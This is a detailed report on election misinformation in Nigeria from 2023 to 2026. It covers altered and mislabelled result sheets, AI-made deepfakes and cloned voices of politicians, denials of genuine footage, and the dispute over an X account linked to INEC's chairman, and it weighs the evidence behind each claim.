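INEC's commissioner for the capital, Aminu Idris, explained the disputed result only on 25 February, four days after the vote, according to *INEC explains disputed result at Kwali voting centre* (Ohanusi, 2026). On the same day, Amupitan (2026), in *Speech by the Chairman, Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC)*, told his state commissioners that the sheet "went so viral" that he had received several phone calls about it. He said that INEC had also answered complaints about a few other altered sheets. INEC declared those results correct after cross-checking them, but its statement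 did not list the polling units, so outsiders cannot repeat the check.

### Osun, August 2026: the accusation against Accord

In Osun State's governorship election on 15 August 2026, the incumbent, Ademola Adeleke of the Accord Party, faced Bola Oyebamiji of the APC. That day, the APC's spokesman in the state, Kola Olabisi, accused Accord members and supporters of circulating "unverified AI-generated election results", according to Peoples Gazette's *Accord Party, Adeleke’s supporters circulating AI-generated governorship results* (2026). He called this a coordinated effort to cause confusion and asked the police to act.

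The APC said its own findings showed that Accord politicians had used AI. The newspaper's report of the statement includes none of these findings. It gives no vote figures or image, and it doesn't identify an AI tool or an account that posted the figures. Peoples Gazette asked Accord for comment but printed no reply. Without knowing which figures the APC meant, nobody could check whether they were false or made with AI.

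INEC declared Adeleke the winner the next morning, with 511,067 votes and a margin of 66,252 (Ogundapo and Suleiman, 2026, *INEC declares Accord's Ademola Adeleke winner of governorship election*). Yiaga Africa judged that the official results reflected the ballots counted at polling units (allAfrica, 2026, *INEC Results Fall Within Independent Projections*). This supports INEC's total, but it doesn't clear Accord's supporters, who could have circulated an invented score before their candidate was declared the winner.

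Some of the figures that circulated that evening are on record, and they came from news organisations. Dataphyte, a data journalism organisation, was adding up the sheets on IReV, and *Adeleke Takes Early Lead with 384,907 Votes* (Soaga, 2026) reported its count. The newspaper Vanguard published two later counts, in *Osun election* (Ajasa, 2026) and *Accord leads APC as results from 94.8% of polling units are recorded* (Oduah, 2026). Arise News published another in *With 95% Of Results Uploaded, Adeleke Takes Commanding Lead In Osun Election*.

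| Published by | Time | Polling units on IReV | Adeleke (Accord) | Oyebamiji (APC) | Adeleke's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soaga | Saturday, 7:47 p.m. | about 78% | 384,907 | 325,910 | 58,997 |
| Ajasa | Saturday night | 3,292 (87.5%) | 439,132 | 379,255 | 59,877 |
| Oduah | Sunday, after midnight | 3,568 (94.8%) | 504,776 | 430,617 | 74,159 |
| Arise News | Sunday, 2:06 a.m. | 3,612 (96.0%) | 509,057 | 425,879 | 83,178 |
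| INEC's declaration, in allAfrica | Sunday morning | all 3,763 | 511,067 | 444,815 | 66,252 |

Between the second Vanguard count and the one from Arise News, the portal gained 44 sheets, yet Oyebamiji's total fell by 4,738 votes. A running total can't fall, so at least one of the two counts is wrong. If the Arise figures were right, the last 151 polling units gave Oyebamiji 18,936 votes and Adeleke 2,010. That is possible, since voters in some Osun units almost all choose the same party, but an error in adding up thousands of handwritten sheets is a simpler explanation.

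Soaga's article puts the total of valid votes at 351,500, fewer than the 384,907 it gives Adeleke alone. This was probably a mistake in a real dashboard or a hurried report, although it would look like a fabrication by the same arithmetic that ruled out 1,219 votes in Kwali.

The APC may therefore have been complaining about honest but untidy counts that showed it losing. Olabisi's argument suggests this, since he said that only INEC may declare results and that results from any other source "could be described as an illegality". That would make every count in the table except the last illegitimate. INEC's position is milder. Its commissioner for Osun, Mutiu Agboke, told online journalists that the uploads are for viewing and are not the final result, according to Osun Defender's *IREV Not For Collation Of Election Results*. It is equally possible that some Accord supporters were posting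 invented totals. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Even proof that AI was used would not settle whether the results were false. Eboesomi (2026), in *Yiaga to deploy AI, PRVT to scrutinise governorship election results*, reported the day before the vote that Yiaga Africa itself would use AI to examine the results. Someone could call the output "AI-generated" whether the software had helped to read genuine result sheets or had invented the figures.

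The APC could also have disputed figures formally at collation. But Ogundapo (2026) reports in *APC officials absent at final collation centre as Adeleke coasts to victory* that none of the party's agents was present when the results reached the state collation centre. The party therefore raised no objection there, where one could have been checked against the result papers, though the agents' absence does not show whether the accusation was true.

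Accord made an unsupported accusation of its own that night. The number of sheets on IReV had been stuck at 3,292 for almost two hours, according to News Central's *IReV Results Upload Resumes, Hits 95%*. Bamidele Salam, a campaign official, alleged a "sinister plan by INEC" to deny Adeleke his "imminent victory" (Oduah, 2026, *Adeleke camp raises alarm over alleged plan to declare Osun poll inconclusive*). Uploads resumed before midnight, and INEC declared Adeleke elected a few hours later.

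### How an accusation became an "AI incident"

The OECD's monitor also has an entry on the Osun case, *AI-Generated Fake Election Results Cause Misinformation in Osun State*. Its summary correctly attributes the claim to the APC, but its reasoning treats the use of AI to generate fake results as a fact because the news article "explicitly mentions" it. The entry concludes that the AI system's use "has directly led to harm". The monitor therefore classifies the case as an incident, a step above the "hazard" label it gave to INEC's September warning.

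AI also wrote this text, and its source is a losing party's statement, which contained no evidence. A researcher who counts the database's incidents without opening them would record Osun as a confirmed case of AI-generated election results.

### The false results that fact-checkers did catch in Osun

CDD Fact Check, the fact-checking service of the Centre for Democracy and Development, a research organisation in Abuja, examined an altered sheet from the same election. An X user had posted a Form EC8A from the Isale Aro Salvation Army 1 polling unit in Osogbo, with a caption blaming the APC's "desperation". *Has the Viral Result of Polls in Osun Governorship Election Been Manipulated?* (2026) found visible discrepancies in the party scores on the posted sheet but none on the original on IReV, and concluded that someone had manipulated the viral version.

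The verdict of "TRUE" on that page means that the sheet had been tampered with, not that it was genuine. The fact-check does not say who did it or how, and it doesn't mention AI. Someone could have edited the photograph or written on a paper copy after the official uploaded the original.

A second sheet was genuine but attributed to the wrong polling unit. On election night an X user posted a form on which Accord beat the APC by 120 votes to 81, and said it was from the polling unit of Gboyega Oyetola, a former governor and now an APC minister. CDD Fact Check's *Did APC lose to Accord at former Osun governor Oyetola’s polling unit?* (2026) reported that the top of the form identified it as unit 13's. News reports had placed Oyetola at unit 10, where the sheet on IReV showed 242 votes for the APC and none for Accord. Forgery-detection software would have found nothing wrong with the image,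 because only the caption was false.

A coalition of Nigerian fact-checkers checked other claims on election day and published its findings in Dubawa's *#OsunDecides2026* (2026). One X user declared that Oyebamiji had won. At 6:10 p.m. the portal had only 2,266 of the 3,763 result sheets, and INEC had announced no winner. A WhatsApp message said that former governors Bisi Akande and Olagunsoye Oyinlola had lost their polling units. The sheets showed that this was true only of Oyinlola, whose unit went to Accord by 125 votes to 85. The APC won Akande's by 181 to 121.

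The coalition also looked into a complaint that INEC had recorded zero votes for Accord instead of 160 at a unit in Ila. An electoral officer confirmed an error in the first count and said staff had corrected it on the spot. On IReV, Accord had 160 votes, the APC 111, three parties one vote each and another party two. These add up to 276, the number of valid votes on the sheet. The video attached to the complaint shows the staff explaining the mistake to voters.

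The next day's edition of Dubawa's *#OsunDecides2026* (2026) covered a TikTok video of a returning officer declaring Adeleke elected. Adeleke had won, but the footage was four years old. It showed Oluwatoyin Ogundipe announcing the 2022 result, whereas Joshua Ogunwole announced the one in 2026. The fact-checkers found the original with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online. This method works well on recycled footage but would be much less useful against a newly generated video of an official, since no earlier copy would exist.

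Only one item in the two logs involved an image that a detection tool judged to be computer-generated or digitally modified. It showed Donald Trump visiting Osun as an election observer and did not concern vote figures.

### What the cases say about frequency and effect

These reports show that Nigerians have circulated altered and mislabelled result sheets and that parties have dismissed genuine ones, but not how common either practice is. Three of the 13 claims in the election-day log were about results, but the fact-checkers chose those 13 from posts they happened to see. They would probably not have seen a forgery shared only in a private WhatsApp group.

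The fact-checks' findings don't mention AI, but AI-made results may still have been in circulation. Comparing a sheet with IReV shows whether the figures are false, but not whether the forger used an image generator, ordinary editing software or a pen. None of the fact-checks on result sheets tried to find out. This method of checking would therefore miss any evidence that AI is increasingly producing false results.

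The effect on voters is just as uncertain. The post claiming that Oyetola had lost his unit had more than 12,000 views, and one post of the altered Osogbo sheet had over 125,000 engagements. Neither number measures how many people believed the posts, and engagements can include replies mocking them. Voting in Osun was already over, so the sheets could not have changed any votes there, though they could have affected whether people accepted the outcome. The fact-checks did not measure that.

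### Disputes that the portal cannot settle

Every successful check relied on IReV having the right sheet with the right figures. A photograph of one of the impossible sheets that reached the portal in 2023 would have matched the official image and still shown a false result.

The arithmetic check can catch some false official sheets. In Akoko Edo, in southern Nigeria, CDD Fact Check confirmed that the official sheet from one polling unit recorded more valid votes than the unit's 558 accredited voters, so the result could not be correct. As in Kwali, the excess could have come from fraud or a clerical error, and the arithmetic alone does not show which.

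Claims about totals are harder to check than claims about single sheets. After the Kogi State governorship election of November 2023, an image shared on WhatsApp alleged 174,183 excess votes across three local government areas, according to CDD Fact Check's *Does IReV show over-voting with 174,183 votes in Adavi, Okehi and Okene*. The accompanying message cited IReV as the source. Citing the portal makes such a number look official, but a reader can confirm it only by going through the sheets for all three areas. Even journalists acting in good faith can easily reach different totals this way, as the Osun counts show.

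Sometimes the official result sheet is not online. INEC held five by-elections on 19 September 2026, the day of Olorunyomi's lecture. At one point, INEC's *Election Results Sheet Viewing Module* listed 1,208 of the 1,666 expected results, or 72.5%. The portal had 291 of 303 sheets for Dawakin Kudu but only 18 of 95 for Disina. A voter in Disina who received a suspicious result sheet at that moment would have found no official image to compare it with in about four out of five cases.

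## Recorded cases of AI-made images, video and voices of politicians

A suspicious recording of a politician is harder to check than a polling unit's result sheet, which anyone can compare with the official image on IReV. No portal stores everything a politician has said, so fact-checkers look for the original footage, listen for unnatural speech and run detection software. They have exposed several AI-made fakes of Nigerian politicians this way. In other well-known cases nobody has established whether AI was involved, and at least one video that a politician blamed on AI was probably genuine.

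### Doctored recordings in the 2023 campaign

On 24 February 2023, the day before the presidential election, an audio recording spread on Twitter and WhatsApp in which Atiku Abubakar, then the candidate of the Peoples Democratic Party (PDP), seemed to be plotting to rig the vote. The other voices resembled those of his running mate, Ifeanyi Okowa, and his campaign's director-general, Aminu Tambuwal. The speaker who sounded like Atiku suggested that they "find any technology that will be used to make sure I emerge".

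Shibayan (2023), in *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa*, checked the recording for the newspaper TheCable that same day and found that someone had spliced together clips from old speeches. The conversation was incoherent, the background noise kept changing, and the voice that said "rig" belonged to none of the three men. The detection tool Deepware also marked the audio as doctored.

Shibayan called the recording a deepfake, but used a dictionary definition that covers any convincing alteration. Joining old clips takes only ordinary editing software. Leadership (2023), an Abuja newspaper, reported a technology expert's view that someone had used AI to clone the voices. According to TechCabal's *Road to 2027*, the Centre for Democracy and Development and the Collaborative Media Project noticed unnatural features that suggested AI-generated speech. The editing and AI explanations could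 both be partly right, if the maker generated the word "rig" and took the rest from speeches. The checkers agreed that the recording was false, but the use of AI has not been proven. Finding the original speeches would have settled much of this, but Shibayan's article does not identify them.

After the vote, TheCable judged another recording doctored, this one of former president Olusegun Obasanjo and Donald Duke, who is now a presidential candidate. In *Circulating audio of Obasanjo, Donald Duke was doctored to mislead Nigerians*, Olagunju (2023) noted that part of it seemed to come from a call by the entertainer Charles Oputa.

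The false videos from that campaign also included both deepfakes and "shallow fakes", which are manipulated by conventional means. Dubawa's *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria’s 2027 elections* attributes the deepfake celebrity endorsements of Peter Obi mainly to enthusiastic supporters outside his official campaign. It lists a video of Tinubu at Chatham House as a shallow fake. That video, which Reuters debunked, showed him facing criticism for an incoherent answer.

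### Voiceovers and generated video in 2024 and 2025

Several of the fakes from 2024 put a false voice over genuine footage of Tinubu. In one, he appeared to attack the BBC over its documentary about the late preacher T.B. Joshua. Africa Check searched for matches to still frames from the video and traced the footage to his new year's address on TVC News, in which he mentioned neither Joshua nor the BBC. The sound was out of sync with his lips, and the voice mispronounced "Lagos" and "Nigeria". Another 2024 video, which TechCabal describes as AI-generated, portrayed him as planning to buy Chelsea football club because its defeats were giving him heart attacks.

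Dubawa's survey covers many more fakes and gives figures for the reach of some. The last row of the table comes from a separate Dubawa fact-check, *Video of soldier inviting Wike to Sambisa forest, AI-generated* (2025).

| Posted | What the material showed | Reported reach | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Tinubu promising petrol at 100 naira a litre | 91,200 views | Genuine 2023 footage with a false voiceover |
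| August 2024 | Donald Trump offering Nigerians free US visas for their votes | 73,500 likes, 17,700 shares | AI-generated |
| May 2025 | Trump talking about Nigeria's oil, politics and military | 421,500 views | AI-generated |
| July 2025 | Obi having tea with Sani Abacha | About 134,000 views | AI-generated |
| Date not given | Trump announcing changes to immigration rules for Nigerians | 871,000 views | AI-generated |
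| November 2025 | A soldier daring Nyesom Wike, the minister for the federal capital, to come to Sambisa Forest | Over 203,000 reactions, 13,000 reshares | AI-generated |

These figures mix views, likes and reactions, so they can't be used to rank the fakes by audience size. The Wike video drew its reactions in two days, after a real, widely reported quarrel over land between the minister and a naval officer. Commenters praised the soldier's bravery.

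The image of Obi with Abacha, the military ruler who died in 1998, also drew on that day's news. On 10 July 2025 Obi denied ever having met him. An X account called Sarki then posted a picture of the two having tea "way back", and a second account added a video version. Dubawa and the news agency PRNigeria judged the content to be AI-generated. The survey does not describe their test, but it reports that a similar picture had circulated of Tinubu having tea with Abacha in the same setting, which anyone could have used as a clue.

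One user replied that the picture, which was fake, proved Obi was a liar. An Obi supporter blamed "Atiku online thugs", without evidence.

Hausa, the most widely spoken language of northern Nigeria, is the only Nigerian language that Dubawa's survey names. The survey mentions a video of Tinubu addressing people in Hausa "despite his linguistic limitations" and another in which he recommends drugs. Many such clips are obvious jokes. The survey also lists staged dances, arrests and boxing matches between politicians. Fakes in Yoruba, Igbo or Pidgin may be rarer, or fact-checkers may be missing them. The detailed investigations into cloned speech have mostly dealt with English recordings.

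### The Florence Ajimobi video

A video that circulated in January 2026 appears to show Florence Ajimobi, a former first lady of Oyo State, declaring war on the PDP before the state's 2027 governorship election. In it, she says "PDP must go" and boasts that her side has money and support at the federal level to match what its opponents have in the state. The PDP governed Oyo, so the remarks could be read as a promise to use federal power against a state government.

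Florence Ajimobi's office called the video a deepfake and said a "digital forensic review" had confirmed that AI had altered her lip movements and voice, according to Arise News' *Florence Ajimobi Denies Viral ‘2027 War’ Video As AI Generated Political Deception*. The article does not name the examiner or the software, and it reports no independent test.

Her denial may well be true, but the only evidence for it comes from the person the video embarrassed. If someone had altered her lips and voice in existing footage, her office could have strengthened its case by publishing the original. The OECD's monitor still recorded the video as an AI incident. The AI-written text of its entry, *AI-Generated Deepfake Targets Nigerian Political Figure Ahead of 2027 Elections*, presents her account as fact, as a later entry did with the APC's accusation in Osun. The video should be classed as an alleged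 AI fake until someone publishes a test of it.

### Tinubu's cloned voice

The evidence is much better for three voice notes that circulated in May 2026. In them, a voice resembling Tinubu's says he will win the election whatever happens. It also says he asked Obi to step down and, after Obi refused, will make insecurity in the South-East worse. In the third note, the voice says he does not want to end the insecurity because his party needs it to raise election funds.

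The voice notes were spread in an altered video of the activist Martins Otse, known as VeryDarkMan. On 26 May, Otse posted a video on Instagram in which he played an old campaign clip of Tinubu telling voters not to give him a second term if he failed to improve the electricity supply. Someone kept the opening of Otse's video and replaced the clip with the voice notes, so that Otse seemed to be reacting to a leak.

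The next day Bayo Onanuga, a special adviser to the president, demanded Otse's prosecution for spreading fake audio. The audio was fake, but FactCheckHub compared the viral clip with the original and found that Otse had not posted the voice notes, according to ICIR's *Presidency goofs, falsely accuses VDM over doctored ‘Tinubu audio’*. ICIR's *Police arrest suspect behind fake Tinubu AI audio, says Presidency* reports that Onanuga later announced an arrest in Benin. The allegation that the suspect made the clip is not a court finding.

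Comparing the two videos proved that someone had inserted the notes, but not that the voice was artificial. Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026) relied on listening and software for the second point. The speech was unusually fast and had no audible breaths. One sentence about Obi broke off mid-word, and the tone and pitch then changed.

Dubawa ran each note through the Hiya Deepfake Detector, which scores authenticity out of 100, and got 45, 2 and 48. Scores of 45 and 48 are hard to interpret alone, so Dubawa also tested genuine speeches by Tinubu. His Eid message scored 97 and his speech at the APC primaries scored 77. A second tool gave the viral audio 25% for authenticity and labelled it a "potential deepfake".

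Testing genuine speech was sensible, but the comparison was not quite fair. The speeches came from television broadcasts and the notes from a re-edited social media clip, so sound quality may explain part of the gap. A genuine WhatsApp message from Tinubu would have been a better control. Still, Dubawa's verdict seems right, because the low scores, the broken speech and the proven editing all support it.

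The TikTok post that Dubawa examined had only 211 likes and 25 shares by 29 May. Copies had also reached Facebook, X and WhatsApp, where the total audience is unknown. According to ICIR, the recording drew wide attention after users including Onanuga attributed it to Otse. The presidency probably helped the fake reach more people by responding before anyone had checked the source.

### Old footage with a new caption

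An old recording presented as new can often mislead people without any fabrication. In July 2026 social media users posted an interview in which Salihu Lukman, a former national vice-chairman of the APC, says the party can win in 2027 only "if they rig". The captions implied that he had just said it. allAfrica's *Interview With Former Vice Chair of Nigeria's Ruling APC* (2026), a reprint from Africa Check, explains how a reverse image search led to the original, which Channels Television had published on 13 June 2024. The on-screen text referred to 25 years of democracy, but Nigeria marked 27 years in 2026.

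Lukman did say those words, and he was talking about the 2027 election. The false date misled viewers about when and in what circumstances he held that opinion, which is a milder deception than inventing a quotation.

The second case changed the meaning of the footage more seriously. Posts from August 2026 claimed that a crowd in Delta State had drowned out Senator Ned Nwoko by chanting Obi's name when he tried to campaign for Atiku. The scene was real but dated from February 2023. As allAfrica's *Old Video of Nigerian Politician Ned Nwoko Campaigning* (2026) explains, Nwoko had since left the PDP and joined the APC, so he would not have been campaigning for Atiku. Another clue to the video's age is that Nwoko chants "PDP" in it, because Atiku has since moved to the ADC. Africa Check linked to more than a dozen copies.

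A reverse image search, which anyone with an internet connection can do for free, solved this case and the mislabelled result sheet in Osun. Detection software would not have helped with either.

Other people made small edits to real footage. In June 2026 the Abuja police dismissed a video that seemed to show officers at a political event with Obi. According to allAfrica's *FCT Police Debunk Altered Viral Video of Peter Obi, Order Investigation* (2026), the police said the officers had gone to the Labour Party's headquarters in 2024 to restore order during a leadership dispute, and Obi had briefly addressed them. They said someone later added campaign posters and captions, but did not mention AI. The police had an interest in denying any endorsement, but others can check the place and occasion they gave.

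Footage of a real crowd is just as easy to mislabel. In November 2026 a video circulated as an ADC rally for Atiku in the south-west, with his campaign details in the corner. Africa Check's *Video of Nigeria's APM Event Falsely Shared As Rally* (2026) found that it showed a concert organised by supporters of another presidential candidate, Seyi Makinde.

### The crowd in Jos

Tinubu campaigned in Jos, the capital of Plateau State, on 14 November 2026. The next day his media aide Dada Olusegun posted on X a picture of a packed campaign ground, captioned "Plateau State for PBAT" (President Bola Ahmed Tinubu). Users accused Olusegun of posting an AI-generated image. allAfrica's *Tinubu's Aide Allegedly Shares Ai-Generated Image of Plateau Campaign Rally* (2026) reports that others shared photographs and video from the venue showing empty seats.

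The empty seats are evidence that part of the stadium was poorly attended at some moment, but they do not prove that the picture was artificial, because a photographer could have chosen a full section or waited for the president to arrive. Several users said the image was obviously AI-generated, but the report includes no forensic analysis and identifies no original photograph. The reporter could not reach Olusegun.

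On 16 November NigerianEye's *Presidency Allegedly Deletes Tinubu's Jos Rally Photo After AI Manipulation Claims* (2026) reported that the image had allegedly disappeared after the backlash. A deletion would not prove the image was fake, since the presidency might also have deleted a genuine picture that was attracting ridicule. It could have answered the accusation by releasing the original file with its time and place, or other photographs taken from the same position. Without such evidence, the use of AI remains an allegation. Even if AI was used, Olusegun might have shared someone else's image without knowing how it was made.

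### How denials work

The liar's dividend is the benefit of passing off genuine evidence as fake. A politician can gain it without persuading everyone, by giving supporters a reason to ignore the evidence and leaving other voters unsure. To prove that a politician has used this tactic, a fact-checker must first show that the evidence is genuine, because the person denying it may be an honest victim of a fake, as Tinubu was in May.

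The audio of the 2023 "religious war" phone call, supposedly between Obi and the church founder David Oyedepo, may be AI-made. Obi's camp called it a deepfake. BusinessDay reported that it had more than 10.3 million views by 10 April 2023 and that Obi's lawyers had sued Peoples Gazette, which had published it.

FIJ, a Nigerian investigative news organisation, tested the call with Deepware, the tool that TheCable had used on the Atiku recording. This time Deepware found neither AI nor any alteration. National Daily's *Obi, Oyedepo trending audio* reports that FIJ also heard vocal features that it considered almost impossible to imitate, and concluded that nobody had used AI. That conclusion was too confident, because a detector can miss a fake, and the argument about vocal features would be weak now that voice cloning is so much better. The test makes the deepfake claim less likely but doesn't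 prove that the conversation took place.

A stronger example, unrelated to voting, came in February 2026, when a TikTok video appeared to show Adams Oshiomhole, an APC senator and former national chairman of the party, massaging a woman's feet on a private jet. His media aide said that AI had made the video, pointed to a supposed mismatch between its first part and the rest, and called for "urgent social media regulation", according to allAfrica. The woman, the South African influencer Leshaan Da Gama, replied on Instagram that the video "wasn't AI", according to a Premium Times report carried by allAfrica.

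Dubawa's *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* (2026) found consistent lighting and none of the blurred fingers or reflections that often reveal generated video. The detection tool Attestiv found no trace of AI. Dubawa compared this with a fake video of the cleric Ahmad Gumi, in which Attestiv had earlier detected a high level of face replacement. A tool from the Chinese company Tencent gave an inconclusive result. Dubawa's multimedia staff thought someone had filmed the scene with a hidden camera.

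Dubawa rated the AI claim false but concluded only that the video was "likely real". That is a fair reading of the evidence, which does not support the headline's "lied". An earlier sexual video targeting Oshiomhole was an AI-manipulated fake, according to Dubawa's survey. A politician who has been the victim of one fake can more plausibly deny the next recording, even if it is real.

### Hostile chants and an unnamed lawmaker

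In November 2026, videos circulated of crowds at political events linked to Tinubu chanting "Ba ma yi, ba ma so", Hausa for "We don't want it". Ibrahim Kabir Masari, the president's special adviser on political matters, told the broadcaster DCL Hausa on 28 November that the footage was made with AI. NigerianEye's *Masari Dismisses Anti-Tinubu Chants as AI-Generated, Defends Islamic Clerics* (2026) reports that he maintained the videos were artificial when the interviewer asked whether the people in them were real.

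Masari argued that people can use technology to create scenes that never happened, which is true but could be said of any video. NigerianEye does not report that Masari or anyone else tested the clips, so there is no proof that they are fake, or that they are real footage being dismissed as fake (the "liar's dividend").

The dispute should be easier to resolve than one about a private phone call, because other people at a public rally probably recorded it from different angles and broadcasters may have uncut footage. Several independent recordings of the chants would make Masari's explanation very hard to believe. If the chants never happened, the campaign could release its own recording. In the meantime, Tinubu's supporters can dismiss videos of hostile crowds as AI, and his critics can do the same with the friendly crowd in Jos.

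Akintunde Babatunde, executive director of CJID, told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that a lawmaker had recently made inflammatory remarks at a campaign rally and then claimed that the clips were manipulated. This second dispute is even harder to assess because allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), which reprints Deutsche Welle's report, does not name the lawmaker, quote the remarks or mention any test of the clips.

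The lawmaker's identity remains unconfirmed, and three senators who publicly disputed viral material in 2026 do not fit the description. Oshiomhole's video was not from a rally. Senate President Godswill Akpabio denied threatening northerners over their support for Tinubu, but *Senate Presidency Denies Viral 2027 Threat Claim Against Northerners, Seeks Probe* (Aborisade, 2026) describes a video that attributed the threat to him, not a recording of him speaking at a rally. Akpabio later took the matter to the State Security Services, according to Peoples Gazette's *Akpabio petitions SSS over anti-North comment credited to him in viral video* (2026).

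The third senator, Shehu Buba, denied that videos showed bandit leaders visiting his house in Bauchi. According to Ehigiator's *Buba Denies Bandit Links, Says Viral Videos Were Manipulated*, he said someone had joined two unrelated clips, one of them showing pilgrims who visited him in 2023. Buba cited a fact-check in support and did not blame AI.

### Which danger is greater

Babatunde told Deutsche Welle that "the deeper danger" is people doubting authentic information because they know convincing AI fakes are possible. In *AI and the Rise of Synthetic Media* (2026), he argued that Nigeria has lived with propaganda for decades and that AI changes how cheaply people can make convincing material and how far it can travel. The two points are connected, since every cheaply made fake that people hear about makes the next claim that real material is fake more believable.

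In the same report, Lois Ugbede, assistant editor at Dubawa, was more concerned about the fakes themselves. She said Dubawa's monitoring showed AI-driven disinformation "becoming commonplace", and that it could influence political debate and voters' behaviour. She gave the example of parties using inflated crowds to exaggerate their support. The range of fakes Dubawa has documented gives her view some support, but the report includes no count over time and no evidence that a fake has changed anyone's vote. Her view and Babatunde's are also not independent, because CJID runs Dubawa.

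Fewer Nigerian cases support Babatunde's argument. Dubawa's test of the Oshiomhole video is the clearest, and Babatunde's own example of the lawmaker cannot be checked. Politicians also dismissed genuine evidence without mentioning AI, as the ADC coalition did with the Anambra result sheets. But his concern matters particularly for the vote count. If a presiding officer announces one result and writes down another, a voter's phone video of the announcement may be the best evidence of the fraud. The officer, or the party that benefits, could then call the video AI-generated.

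## Investigations into INEC's chairman's alleged X account and the voters' register

INEC has also investigated suspected fakes in its own affairs. In April 2026 it cleared its chairman over an embarrassing post, which it called a fabrication. In October it admitted that some of its registration officers had put AI-generated photographs into the voters' register. INEC ran or commissioned both investigations.

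### The post and the account

On 10 April, screenshots spread showing the X account @joashamupitan replying "Victory is sure" to a post. According to ICIR's *Digital footprints link INEC Chairman to pro-APC X account*, the reply was to Dayo Israel, a former national youth leader of the APC, who was celebrating the party's win in a largely Igbo part of Lagos. Critics dated the reply to March 2023, more than two years before Amupitan became INEC's chairman.

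As a law professor in 2023, Amupitan was free to support a party. The post became serious because he will now oversee Tinubu's attempt at re-election, and because INEC issued a statement the same day denying that he had any personal account on X and saying that he had "at no time engaged in partisan commentary". Proof that the post was genuine would have shown both that Amupitan had sympathised with a party in 2023 and that INEC had misled the public in 2026.

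Whoever controlled the account quickly renamed it @Sundayvibe00, locked it and labelled it a parody. Menas Associates' *INEC chairman faces scrutiny over alleged social media posts* (2026) reported that the account dated from September 2022 and that its old posts had been deleted. Someone opened a second account under the abandoned name on 10 April, paid to have it verified and posted only about INEC.

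Peoples Gazette's *INEC chairman Amupitan disowns post backing Tinubu in 2023, says tweet fabricated* (2026) said the account was created in April. That date fits the second account but not the original, so it probably reflects an early confusion between the two. A day later, the newspaper disputed Amupitan's denial. Its *Joash Amupitan lied, digital footprint confirms INEC boss was pro-Tinubu, APC campaigner* (2026) linked his Yahoo address and phone number to the account that had posted the reply.

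### What the contact details can prove

Critics circulated phone numbers, email addresses and records from data breaches. They also used identity data from OPay, a mobile payments company, and from the bank verification number (BVN), which links a person's bank accounts to one identity.

In an article that ICIR republished, FactCheckHub said it took Amupitan's phone number and two email addresses from a CV published online, and confirmed with OPay and the caller-identification app Truecaller that the number was his. Truecaller also listed a third email address. FactCheckHub then started X's account recovery process, which shows partly hidden contact details for an account. It said one phone number closely matched Amupitan's and two email addresses were consistent with his.

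The OPay and BVN data show only whose phone number it is, so the link to the X account depends on the recovery test. Because X hides most of the characters, a single match could be a coincidence, but three matches with the man whose name was on the account are hard to attribute to chance. An impersonator might have entered his details deliberately, but would probably have needed access to his inbox or phone, because X normally sends a code to an address or number before accepting it.

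FactCheckHub did not declare Amupitan the owner of the account. It said that doing so would require login history, IP addresses and device records, which are not public. It also warned against relying on Grok, X's chatbot, whose replies to users had attributed the account to him.

On 14 April, Senate President Akpabio argued that the remark was harmless because it didn't say which party's victory was sure, according to First Daily. This made INEC's position more awkward, because INEC said its chairman had never made the remark.

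### INEC's forensic finding

On 20 April Oketola announced that a forensic investigation had "conclusively" established that Amupitan had no personal X account, BusinessDay reported. INEC described the investigation as independent, but INEC had commissioned it, and the statement did not name the investigators.

The most important finding was that the reply carried a time 13 minutes earlier than the post it answered. A genuine reply cannot come first, and a time zone difference would not explain a 13-minute gap. If the investigators read the times correctly, the screenshot was false. Amupitan could still have owned the account, even if someone forged one of its posts. First Daily's summary also describes a reply from 2026, whereas the critics were discussing one from 2023, so it is unclear whether both sides were examining the same reply.

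The other findings are weaker:

- The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, had no record of the account before April 2026. But INEC's own investigators dated the account to September 2022. The archive had therefore missed it for more than three years and could have missed its posts as well.
- The reply was absent from the live conversation on X, from which INEC concluded that it had never existed. It would also be absent if the account's owner had deleted it.
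- INEC read the sudden renaming as an impersonator's damage control. A frightened genuine owner might have done the same.
- The investigators found at least seven fake Facebook and Instagram accounts in Amupitan's name. These make impersonation more plausible, but they don't show who ran the account on X.

INEC and FactCheckHub reported contradictory results from the recovery test. INEC's investigators said that repeated attempts had found no link to Amupitan's email addresses or phone numbers. Both reports could be honest if someone changed the account's contact details between the tests. The investigators might also have searched for the name @joashamupitan, which by then led to the second account, while FactCheckHub used the original account's permanent ID. INEC accepted that some of the circulating phone numbers and email addresses were Amupitan's, according to CityPost's *Fake X Account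 Scandal*.

CityPost also reported that INEC believed someone had probably used AI to generate or alter the content. None of the published findings includes a test for AI, and anyone can fake a screenshot of a three-word post with ordinary editing software. The fabrication and the use of AI are therefore separate allegations.

Charles Awuzie, who described himself as the head of a cybersecurity team in Johannesburg, called INEC's report "conclusion-heavy but evidence-light". Idakwo (2026), in *Forensic Report On INEC Chairman Sparks Credibility Debate Among Cybersecurity Experts*, reported his complaint that INEC's report contained no login records, device data or account of its methods. It also lacked hash values, the digital fingerprints that let others confirm that a file has not changed. Awuzie's list of missing software is less persuasive because one item, Maltego, is a tool for the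 open-source research he considered too shallow. He thought Amupitan could still be innocent.

His main criticism holds. FactCheckHub described its steps, so another journalist could repeat them as long as the account's details stayed the same, but outsiders could not repeat INEC's investigation. The public evidence connects the account to Amupitan's contact details but does not establish who wrote the reply or whether the screenshot was genuine.

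INEC passed the report to law enforcement and said it wanted the account's creators traced and prosecuted, according to Vanguard's *Forensic probe clears Amupitan in partisan X account posts, says INEC* (2026). A criminal investigation could settle the matter if it obtained X's login records, but until then INEC's finding is a defence by a party with a stake in the outcome.

### How the photographs came to light

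The second affair concerned the voters' register, which section 19(1) of the Electoral Act obliges INEC to display for seven days, both locally and online, at least 90 days before a general election. For a vote on 16 January, the deadline was 18 October. INEC displayed the preliminary register locally from 9 to 15 October but did not put it online until 26 October (Suleiman, 2026, *INEC publishes preliminary voter register online after missing legal deadline*).

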